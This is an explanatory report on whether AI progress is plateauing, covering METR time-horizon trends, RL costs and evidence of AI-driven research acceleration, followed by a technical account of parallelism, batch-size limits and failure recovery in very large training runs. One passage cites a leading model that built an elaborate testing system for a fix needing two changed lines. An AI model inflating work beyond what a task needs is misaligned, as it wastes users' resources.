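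In the two-part model, several S-curves can combine to look like one steady rise. Suppose a new method appears every 14 months and each multiplies the time horizon by ten. Suppose also that each method's contribution follows an S-curve on a logarithmic scale, with the middle 80% of its gain arriving over about a year. The combined horizon then stays within 12% of a smooth exponential that doubles about every four months. METR's measurements could not distinguish the two curves.

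Suppose that no new method follows the latest one. When that method is at its midpoint, the horizon is exactly on trend. Seven months after the midpoint, the horizon is 16% below the trend, and after 14 months it is about a third of the trend value. By then the method has delivered 99% of its gain. Even a shortfall that large would fit inside an interval as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, so forecasters might need results from several models to confirm a plateau that had already arrived.

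Ge and colleagues conclude that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, which the existing data cannot show. The S-curve theory of technologies describes how one method replaces another, but it does not predict when the next method will appear either.

### What followed earlier announcements of a plateau

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that larger models were disappointing the companies that built them. Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* collects the reports. According to them, OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. An upcoming version of Google's Gemini was also reported to be below internal expectations, and Anthropic was reported to have delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. The newsletter's author had suspected diminishing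 returns for almost a year and expected the disappointments to continue.

Industry leaders disagreed about what the reports meant. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI denying there was a wall. Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw no sign of levelling off but said that progress could stop at any time. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, thought the age of scaling had given way to a new age of discovery.

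OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Its gains were modest, roughly in line with the scaling law for loss, so the reports were largely right about larger pretraining runs. But the reports were a poor guide to capability. OpenAI had already released a preview of o1, built on GPT-4o and trained to reason at length. GPT-4o was probably no larger than GPT-4, yet o1's time horizon was ten times GPT-4's. Most of that increase must have come from RL, longer reasoning and other changes that did not require a larger model. Nguyen and Fithian's easy stretch makes the tenfold increase look more impressive than it was.

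After o1, outsiders can no longer separate the contributions as cleanly. OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which again suggests that RL contributed to the gains. But pretraining has also improved. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published a record in November 2026 of how the perplexity of its pretraining (e raised to the power of the loss) had improved over time.

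GPT-5 also prompted doubts when it came out in August 2025. In a forum discussion of METR's results, *tdko's Shortform* (2025), one user noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for the previous best. Another user replied that this seemed like strong evidence against a forecast that growth would keep accelerating and the 80% horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025. That user did not expect any model to reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year.

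GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 1.5 times that of o3, released less than four months earlier. This is almost exactly the growth that METR's original seven-month doubling time predicts, so GPT-5 fell short only of forecasts that progress would accelerate. By early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached an 80% horizon of four hours. The faster forecast was off by only a few months, although the comparison is inexact because METR had changed its tasks.

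Optimistic forecasters have also been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be above 15 hours. Less than two months later, after METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote that the prediction already looked much too conservative.

### The costs of continuing

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. Part of his argument is that a model gets much less information per token from RL than from pretraining. Every token provides feedback in pretraining, whereas an RL reward for a right or wrong answer provides at most one bit of information, even if the model generated 10,000 tokens to reach that answer. Ord also argues that skills learned through RL carry over less well to other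 tasks.

Developers could expand RL with little extra compute only while it was a small part of training. If RL makes up 1% of a model's training compute, ten times as much RL increases the total by only 9%. Once RL makes up half, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. With longer reasoning, the developer pays for extra computation on every question instead of once during training. Ord therefore suspects that part of the rise in METR's horizons reflects much higher spending per task.

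This is a strong argument that the gains of 2024 and 2025 will not be repeated at the same price. It is a weaker argument about total progress, because it assumes that no one finds a cheaper method. A similar argument about pretraining would have been correct in 2023, but it would not have accounted for the gains from reasoning.

In *When will language models be good enough?* (2026), the computer scientist Colin Raffel asks whether developers will want to keep paying for better models. He compares language models to aircraft, which kept getting faster until the 1960s, when Boeing treated the 747 as a side project to its planned supersonic airliner. Sixty years later, airliners still resemble the 747. Supersonic flight was possible, but halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the cost and noise. Language models could likewise stop improving when better ones are possible but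 not worth the cost.

Raffel cites an Epoch AI estimate that training costs grow about fivefold each year, and leaked documents suggesting that OpenAI spends roughly $10 billion on training. At that rate, $10 billion would become $1.25 trillion after three years. As an example of wasted capability, he describes a leading model that built an elaborate testing system to fix a small display fault that needed only two changed lines.

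But by Raffel's own figures, a freeze on spending would not stop progress. He cites another Epoch estimate, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with constant compute would have the equivalent of ten times as much after a little over two years. Some users' demand for the best models is also still growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its November 2026 account of how its researchers use AI, values the median researcher's daily use at $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than a month earlier. These researchers do not pay for their own use, so the figure is weak evidence about what ordinary customers would pay.

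### Steady progress or acceleration

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that AI progress is fast but not accelerating, and disputes the idea that AI will improve itself at an ever-increasing rate. He estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Each advance is harder than the last, so some of the help from AI goes into keeping the old pace. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology and does not predict a plateau, but he says he could be wrong.

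Two months later, Naam compared the benchmark trends with records of real work inside AI companies. Models reached 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Converting Epoch's index into METR's hours gives horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If real-world horizons doubled as fast as benchmark ones, the 33-fold gap would matter little, because it is only about five doublings. Naam says they do not, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

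OpenAI's summary of similar data seems to show the opposite. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

A rough calculation can reconcile the two accounts. If METR's formula applies and the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Success improved most on the longer tasks, which flattens the fitted curve, so estimated reliability on short tasks hardly changed. The 80% figures extrapolate far below the lengths measured, and OpenAI warned, according to iXBT, that employees may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Even so, these numbers show rapid growth in the difficult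 work that agents sometimes complete, but something close to a plateau in the work they complete dependably.

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data. METR reported on 5 November 2026 that the scores of Anthropic's models on a version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

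The result depends partly on models that the public has not seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace, but that this reading is hard to maintain once the internal models are included. Naam replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs explain much of the gain. That analysis need not contradict METR, because spending on staff and experiments can rise faster even when training compute does not.

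Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. METR saw no significant shortage of ideas, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about such obstacles several times during the investigation and had little confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the part of the report most relevant to whether a plateau is near.

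## Why one training run is hard to spread over more chips

Training compute has grown largely because developers keep adding chips to their biggest runs. The scaling law for loss doesn't include the number of chips, but a run's speed depends on that number because chips have to keep exchanging results and each training step has to wait for the previous one.

### One step on 16,384 chips

In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 H100s, NVIDIA's leading chip at the time. At the same speed per chip, a single H100 would have needed about 3,000 years. The run no longer shows how large training runs can be, but it is a good worked example because Meta published its layout in unusual detail.

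Memory is another reason to divide the work. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 810 gigabytes (GB), and an H100 chip holds only 80 GB. According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on network traffic in training, the total memory needed is often 4 to 10 times the size of the model, so a single replica (a complete copy of the model) needs roughly 40 to 100 chips. Meta used 128 replicas of 128 chips each.

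For most of the run, each step processed a batch of 16.8 million tokens, divided into 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens. Each replica received 16 sequences. A replica's chips were divided into 16 groups of eight, and each group held about eight of the model's 126 layers. The first group applied its layers to a sequence and passed the tokens' lists of numbers to the second group, and so on to the last group, which calculated the loss. The backward pass then went through the groups in reverse and computed each chip's gradient, which lists how the loss changes with each of that chip's parameters. The replicas then averaged their gradients, and every chip updated its parameters. Each step took about six seconds.

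This layout combines three ways of dividing the work, and mixture-of-experts (MoE) models add a fourth. The traffic figures below are calculated for Llama 3's layout at two bytes per number.

| Form | What it divides | What the chips send | Traffic received per chip per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | Gradients, once per step | 13 GB |
| Tensor parallelism | Each matrix | Partial results, several times in every layer | 240 GB |
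| Pipeline parallelism | The stack of layers | Tokens' lists, from one group of layers to the next | 1 GB |
| Expert parallelism | The experts in an MoE layer | Tokens' lists, to and from the chosen experts | Not used |

In data parallelism, each replica computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The replicas then perform an all-reduce, which sums the gradients and gives each replica the total. For every parameter it holds, each chip receives about two numbers, a partial sum and then the final sum. Over a 50 GB per second link, 13 GB takes a quarter of a second, and most of this can happen during the backward pass. But the traffic does not shrink when each replica has less to compute. If 16 times as many replicas shared the same batch, the computation would take about 0.4 seconds per step, but the exchange would still take 0.25 seconds.

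Tensor parallelism needs far more traffic. Each chip holds a slice of a matrix and often computes only part of each sum, so the chips must combine their partial sums before starting the next operation. Sending 240 GB at 50 GB per second would take 4.8 seconds, most of the step. Meta therefore kept this traffic within each server, where the links between the eight chips are about nine times as fast.

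Pipeline parallelism sends little, but it leaves chips idle. The last group has nothing to do until the first sequence reaches it, and the first group then waits for the backward pass to return. With S groups and m pieces of work, the idle share is

(S − 1) / (S − 1 + m)

With 16 groups and 16 sequences, the idle share is 48%. Engineers reduce it by interleaving, in which each group holds several separate stretches of the model and every sequence passes through the groups several times. With eight stretches per group, the idle share would fall to about 10%, but pipeline traffic would be roughly eight times as high. A newer schedule fills the gaps with work on the parameters' gradients, which no other group depends on. It can remove the idle time completely if each replica has at least 2S − 1 pieces of work, or 31 here.

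In expert parallelism, different chips hold different experts, and each token's list of numbers is sent to the chips that hold the experts chosen for it. If one expert gets more than its share of tokens, the chips with the other experts wait. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) argue that these four forms of parallelism are the only ways to split the matrix multiplications that make up most of the arithmetic. They also show that it is best to scale up all four together in a large cluster, because scaling up only one soon creates too much traffic.

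### How much of the chips' speed training uses

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that a run uses. For a model with N parameters,

utilization = 6 × N × tokens per second / (number of chips × peak speed per chip)

Meta reported that training Llama 3 405B used 43% of the chips' peak compute on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384. The total batch size stayed the same, so doubling the chips halved the number of sequences per model replica from 32 to 16 and left more idle time in the pipeline.

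Other developers' figures are similar. ByteDance reported 55% for a model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 older chips in 2024. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips that year, and its published token count and chip-hours imply about 35%. In 2025 Meta reported 390 trillion operations per second per chip for the largest Llama 4 model on 32,000 chips, or 39%. The DeepSeek and Llama 4 percentages are shares of the chips' peak speed for 16-bit numbers. Both developers did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, and the percentages are half as large when measured against that peak. The runs differ too much to show a clear trend, but the percentages do not collapse between 2,000 and 32,000 chips. These figures exclude time lost to failures.

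Keeping utilization at this level takes a lot of engineering. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) describes training jobs that speed up well as the first few servers are added and then plateau, while the time per step begins to fluctuate. Teams often respond by changing the batch size or the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates), even though the cause can be the network connecting the servers.

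*MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for modelling training systems, estimates the cost of an exchange from the message size M, the link speed B, the number of participants n and the delay α for each hop. If the participants form a ring and pass data to their neighbours, the time is

2 × (n − 1)/n × M/B + 2 × (n − 1) × α

For Llama 3's gradients, M is 6.3 GB and n is 128, so the part that depends on M takes a quarter of a second. With a delay of 10 microseconds, the other part adds only 0.0025 seconds. But if the software sent the same data as 1,000 small messages, one after another, the delays would add up to 2.5 seconds. Engineers had this problem on the Swiss supercomputer Alps while training the open model Apertus on up to 4,096 chips. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), communication became the main bottleneck once the run was stable, and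 merging many small gradient exchanges into fewer large ones helped.

A single slow link can also hold up every chip. Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, simulated a system of 16 chips and cut one chip's link capacity by 50 to 88%. Every fixed communication schedule slowed to the speed of that link. Recalculating the schedule around it made the exchange up to 7.1 times as fast.

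### The critical batch size

Enlarging the batch lets a developer add replicas without giving each one less work. This helps at first because the gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction for the whole training text, and a larger batch averages away some of the noise. Once the estimate is accurate, more averaging hardly changes the direction, so increasing the amount of data per step beyond this point, called the critical batch size, saves few steps.

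In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described the trade-off with a formula:

(S/S_min − 1) × (D/D_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps and D the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss. S_min is the value of S with an unlimited batch size, and D_min is the value of D with a very small one. The critical batch size is D_min/S_min.

| Batch size, relative to critical | Steps, relative to minimum | Tokens, relative to minimum |
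|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Increasing the batch size from a tenth of the critical batch size to the critical batch size cuts the number of training steps by 82% and takes 1.8 times as many tokens. The next tenfold increase cuts the steps by only 45% and takes 5.5 times as many tokens, and therefore 5.5 times as much compute.

The formula isn't quite right, since it implies that the smallest possible batch always uses data most efficiently. With AdamW, the most common optimizer, the best batch is much larger and grows with the amount of training text. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, instead splits the data term of the loss formula into one term for batch size and one for steps:

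L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/S^γ

M is the batch size in tokens, and the capital and Greek letters other than L, N, M and S are fitted constants. If the number of steps is fixed, enlarging the batch shrinks B/M^β towards zero but leaves C/S^γ unchanged, so the loss has a floor similar to the one created by a fixed supply of text. In one of Schaipp's two datasets, the fitted irreducible loss E was near zero, which is impossible for real text, so the law is a better guide to batch size than to loss.

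Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly. They took copies of two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in training, and trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. They then looked for the largest batch that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss from smaller batches. In both models, the critical size was near zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a batch size that doubled twice during training, and it reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps. They found that the older method, which estimates the critical size from the noise in the gradients, underestimated it by several orders of magnitude.

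*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) chooses its batches using an earlier fit, in which the critical batch size for a whole run is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For Llama 3 405B, which was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, that is 36 million tokens. Meta could therefore have roughly doubled its batch and kept about 36,000 chips busy with the same layout. To use more chips than that, it would have had to put more of them into each replica, which increases the traffic inside replicas.

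The critical batch size grows more slowly than the number of training tokens. Under this fit, ten times the tokens allow a batch about three times as large, so the number of steps still grows 3.4-fold. Schaipp also compares fits for the best batch size rather than the critical one, and in these the batch grows between 2.4-fold and 4.9-fold for the same increase in tokens. This uncertainty matters a great deal for very large runs.

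### A minimum time for every step

A cluster must run training steps one after another, and the layers within each step in order, no matter how many chips it has. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified transformer, each layer needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass that cannot overlap. They found that even the smallest multiplications take about 4.5 microseconds on a chip, mostly to start the operation. They allow about the same time for the network, and so assume that each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds.

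With 126 layers, a step then takes at least 4 × 126 × 9 microseconds, or 4.5 milliseconds. Llama 3 405B needed about 930,000 steps, so the run would have taken at least about 70 minutes even with unlimited chips. The actual steps took nearly 1,400 times as long as this minimum, so latency (the delay before a result arrives) made no practical difference.

A much larger run would be different. Suppose a developer has three months, or 7.9 million seconds, to train a model with 100 layers on batches of 4 million tokens.

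1. The minimum time per step is 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 0.0036 seconds.
2. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion steps.
3. At 4 million tokens each, these steps process about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. With 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has about 440 trillion parameters.
5. By the formula 6ND, the run takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

No number of chips could complete a larger run of this kind in three months. The limit is proportional to the square of

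batch size × duration / (layers × minimum time per multiplication)

Doubling the batch or the duration would therefore raise it fourfold, and so would halving the number of layers or the latency.

### Where utilization starts to fall

Utilization falls well before a run becomes impossible, because dividing a matrix multiplication among more chips reduces each chip's arithmetic faster than its data. If eight chips share a multiplication by halving all three of its dimensions, each does an eighth of the arithmetic but handles a quarter of the data. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory, so it needs matrices with about 900 rows and columns to stay busy. Moving data between chips is even slower than moving it to or from memory.

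Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the best way to divide a run across chips. They assumed a three-month run, 20 tokens per parameter, no failures, and tokens split equally among experts. They let the critical batch size grow with the sixth root of training compute and used DeepMind's 2022 models as a guide to model depth. They looked for the point where utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

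| Hardware | Ordinary models (FLOP) | MoE models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100s with a standard 2024 network | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All latencies cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| The fast links inside a server extended to the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

For comparison, 100,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilization would complete about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, among the highest published estimates. The first limit in the table, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, is 40 times the Grok 4 estimate, and the latency limit is about 40,000 times that estimate. If the largest runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year, the rate in the 2024 analysis, they would reach the first limit in early 2028 and the latency limit in late 2032. Developers disclose little about their newest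 runs, so the gap may already be smaller.

Cost may stop developers sooner. At 40% utilization, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take more than 6 million H100s for three months. At the 2024 rental price of $3.50 an hour, the run would cost about $50 billion.

### What would move the limits

Faster chips do not automatically raise the limit. In the simulation, H100s reach theirs slightly earlier than the previous generation, at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁸ for ordinary models, because each server became about three times as fast at arithmetic but its network connection only twice as fast. Connecting more chips with fast links helps more. NVIDIA's later systems connect 72 chips this way instead of eight, a step towards the third row of the table. Latency is harder to improve, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold reduction is about the most that technology like today's allows.

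Larger batches could raise the limit much more. When the simulation used a fit from DeepSeek, in which batch size grows roughly with the cube root of compute, the limit for ordinary models rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this rather optimistic. The D^0.47 fit and Schaipp's newer one fall between their two assumptions about batch size. If the critical batch size follows these fits, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula gives a limit of roughly 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Both fits come from runs millions of times smaller, so this estimate is very uncertain.

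The optimizer also affects how large a batch is useful. In 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubted that optimizers that use more information than AdamW would ever be practical for the largest runs. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, tested two optimizers that treat each matrix as a whole instead of adjusting every parameter separately. In models with up to 72 billion parameters, both maintained model quality with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's results got worse. For a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the 2024 analysis assumed a batch of about 27 million tokens. A batch of 100 million would raise the limit about 14-fold, if it stayed useful at that scale. However, these optimizers need whole matrices, and tensor parallelism splits matrices across chips, so the chips have to do extra work to recombine them.

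*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that in runs of 10.4 billion tokens, the best loss changed by no more than 0.004 for batches between 256,000 and 2 million tokens, although the D^0.47 fit gives a critical batch size of 1.2 million tokens for that much text. An unusual optimizer may also explain this smaller result.

Most of the parameters in an MoE model can also tolerate larger batches, because each expert processes only some of the tokens. If a model sends each token to eight of 256 experts, a batch of 100 million tokens gives each expert about 3 million. The layers that all tokens share still process the whole batch, so Khona and colleagues expect those layers to limit the batch size.

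Wider and shallower models would need fewer sequential steps. DeepSeek-V4's larger model has four times as many parameters as Llama 3 405B but 61 layers instead of 126. Halving the depth quadruples the latency limit. Researchers know little about how much quality a model loses when it is much shallower than usual.

Training small models on a lot of text lowers the latency limit. At the same batch size, the 1,600 tokens per active parameter that Alibaba used for Qwen3 would reduce it from 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to 3 × 10²⁹. But such long runs can use larger batches, and quadrupling the batch size would raise the limit 16-fold.

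### Meta's network for more than 100,000 chips

A cluster of this size no longer fits in one building, so its design has to account for the distance between chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta arranges its chips in racks, groups the racks into zones, and connects several zones in each building. Latency is 7 times as high between racks in a zone as within a rack, 15 times as high between zones, and 30 times as high between buildings.

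Network capacity also falls with distance. Links between zones and between buildings have an over-subscription ratio of 1:2.8, meaning the chips together can send 2.8 times as much data as those links can carry. If every chip sent data out of its zone at once, each would get about 36% of its normal speed.

In the Llama 3 example, sending the tensor-parallel traffic at 36% of 50 GB per second would take more than 13 seconds per step, twice as long as the whole step actually took. Sending the gradients at that rate would take 0.7 seconds, much of which could overlap with the backward pass. Meta therefore keeps each replica inside one zone or building and sends only the gradients between buildings.

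The cluster runs 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of chips, and a step takes about 20 seconds. Corresponding chips in different replicas form a ring, and each exchanges data with only its two neighbours, which limits congestion on the shared links. With 16 replicas, an exchange takes 30 consecutive transfers. If a transfer within a rack took 10 microseconds (an invented figure), one between buildings would take 300, and the delays would total less than a hundredth of a second per exchange.

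Exchanging gradients also uses some of each chip's computing units to add them up. Salpekar and colleagues cut the number from four to two of the H100's 132 units, leaving more for training.

### Training across distant sites

Developers may want to use several sites because no single one has enough electricity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so even 1,000 kilometres adds little to a 20-second step. Capacity is the greater difficulty. A model with 2 trillion parameters has 4 trillion bytes of gradients at two bytes per parameter. Exchanging them in full between two sites every 20 seconds requires 1.6 trillion bits per second in each direction, which dedicated fibre can carry. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in 2025.

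With slower connections, the sites have to exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then average their changes to the parameters, apply the average with a second optimizer, and all continue from the updated parameters. Exchanging every 500 steps would reduce the average traffic in the example to about 3 billion bits per second. In a later version, Streaming DiLoCo, the sites send only part of the model at a time and keep training during the transfer, which avoids sudden peaks in traffic.

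However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so their average may be worse than a model that all the sites had updated together at every step. The first DiLoCo experiments, with eight groups of chips and models of up to 400 million parameters, roughly matched synchronous training. In 2025, Google researchers tested a wider range of sizes. With eight groups, the loss was about 4% higher than in synchronous training for a 35-million-parameter model, but only about 1% higher for one with 2.4 billion parameters. With two groups, the difference almost disappeared at the larger sizes. By the C4 formula, even a 1% difference in loss is equivalent to about a fifth of the compute for a 2.4-billion-parameter model.

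In 2024, Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens. The company used up to 112 H100s on three continents and reported that they spent 83% of the time computing. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a six-hundredth of the compute for Llama 3 405B, so it is weak evidence about the quality of a frontier model trained this way.

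Loose synchronization reduces the load on the network between sites but does not remove the latency limit, since each site must still run its own steps in order. RL is easier to spread out because the chips that generate answers need new parameters only occasionally, and they send back text, which is tiny compared with gradients.

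## Hardware failures and recovery in very large clusters

The utilization figures in the previous section cover only the time a cluster is running. A large cluster also spends time stopped, because in synchronous training one broken component halts every chip. Adding chips makes these stops more frequent and can make each one longer.

### Why one failure stops every chip

When a chip fails, its gradients never arrive, and the other chips can't easily continue without it. The rest of its replica needs the part of the model it held, and the communication software, usually NVIDIA's NCCL library, fixes the list of participating chips when the job starts. Engineers therefore usually stop the whole job, replace the faulty server, and restart all the chips from the last checkpoint.

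The best-known record of failures comes from Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 405B, which used up to 16,384 chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026), a report by a company that makes cluster-management software, cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. This is about one interruption per chip every six years, so the individual parts were fairly reliable.

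### From the failure to the next training step

Recovery starts with detecting the failure and finding the faulty machine. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports that failures with a clear error message took about a minute to detect and another 2 to 15 minutes to locate. Hangs are harder to detect and locate because the chips wait for one another without writing anything to their logs, and NCCL times out only after 30 or 60 minutes. Engineers needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose one hang by hand.

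Meta speeds this up with a tool that collects records from every chip every 5 to 20 seconds and works out which chips are waiting for which. The chain of waits leads to the chip holding up the job. Salpekar and colleagues tested the tool by causing about 1,500 hangs in jobs with hundreds of chips, and it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

The job then needs a replacement server. At Meta, returning all the chips to the company's cloud and requesting a new set took up to five minutes. Keeping a few spare servers ready avoids most of this delay. ByteDance estimates how many servers might fail at once and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, which means four spares for a job on 1,024 servers.

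Next, the chips have to reconnect. This took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips at Meta but about 200 seconds with 98,000, so six times as many chips took about 12 times as long. Meta had already modified NCCL to make this step faster.

The chips also have to start the training software and load the checkpoint. At Meta, this took hardly any longer on larger clusters, but loading can be slow even on a small one. In the cluster that Lablup studied, which trained on 480 of its 504 chips, loading the checkpoint and training data took 33 minutes on average, while the storage system ran at only about a fifth of its maximum read speed.

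Finally, the first training step is slow because the software has to compile code and prepare the next batches of data. At Meta, it could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. The whole recovery took up to 10 minutes with about 100,000 chips. Most of these timings come from single runs, because Meta could not afford to repeat experiments of this size.

### How often to save a checkpoint

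After a restart, the cluster also has to repeat the work it did since the last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces the repeated work but spends more time on saving. If a save takes time δ, the interval between saves is T, and the average time between failures is M, the share of time lost is roughly

δ/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the repeated work, since a failure comes on average halfway through an interval. The sum is smallest when

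T = √(2δM)

Engineers call this the Young/Daly rule. In Lablup's cluster, each save paused training for about 18 seconds and a run failed on average every 56.2 hours, so the best interval between saves was 45 minutes. The operators saved every 133.5 minutes. They lost 0.22% of the time to saving and 1.98% to repeated work, for a total of 2.2%. At the best interval, each loss would have been about 0.67%, for a total of 1.3%.

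With the best interval between saves, the fraction of time lost is √(2δ/M), where δ is the time a save takes and M is the mean time between failures. This fraction doubles when the number of chips quadruples, because M falls to a quarter. If a cluster failed every 18 minutes and a save still took 18 seconds, the best interval would be 3.3 minutes and the cluster would lose 18% of its time. A very large cluster therefore needs much faster saves.

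ByteDance saves the training state after every step. Each server copies its part of the state to ordinary memory and, when the network is idle, to another server that is unlikely to be taken out of service at the same time. In a test on 16,384 chips, each save held up training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for a standard method, and training was less than 1% slower than without any saves. After a failure, the cluster repeats about one step of work, and most of the remaining lost time is time when the cluster is idle.

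### Meta's figures for 32,000 and 100,000 chips

Salpekar and colleagues report that a recurring training job on about 32,000 chips at Meta had an effective training time (the share of elapsed time in which the cluster makes progress) of 95 to 97%. They measured 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight chips per server, the whole cluster would be interrupted once every 2.6 hours and lose roughly 5 to 8 minutes each time.

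Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. The chips' high-bandwidth memory was the largest single cause, at 23%. Devices attached to the servers' internal connections, including storage drives with faulty firmware, were next at 18%. Faults in the chips' computing units used to be the main cause, but Meta had reduced them to 7% by fixing specific problems and quickly removing chips that malfunctioned.

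The expected share of time spent training is much lower at 100,000 chips. Salpekar and colleagues assume a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery, which leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. The 44% is a calculation, because Meta did not run a synchronous job of that size long enough to measure it.

It also leaves out the work repeated after each failure. Meta writes a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. A synchronous job that trained for only 8 minutes between failures would usually fail before its next checkpoint, so it would have to save far more often.

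The 18-minute figure is hard to reconcile with the measurements at 32,000 chips. If failures grew in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every 50 minutes, or about every 30 minutes at the higher failure rate of the Llama 3 run. Salpekar and colleagues call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another, and they don't explain why failures should be almost three times as frequent per chip. Newer equipment or the extra network links between buildings might be responsible, but the paper gives no evidence for either.

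If a failure occurred every 50 minutes and recovery still took 10 minutes, synchronous training would be effective 80% of the time.

### Restarting one replica while the others train

Salpekar and colleagues propose Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism (FT-HSDP), a design in which a failure stops only one replica. This works because the replicas depend on one another only to exchange gradients.

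1. If a gradient does not arrive within 60 seconds, the healthy replicas remove the failed replica from the exchange.
2. In each healthy replica, a lead chip checks that every chip received the complete sum. If they all did, they update their parameters. Otherwise they discard the gradients and repeat the step.
3. The healthy replicas continue with less data per step. Meanwhile the failed replica gets a new server, reconnects its own chips and restarts its software.
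4. The returning replica copies the latest parameters from the others while they compute the next step. It then joins the exchange with a gradient of zero.

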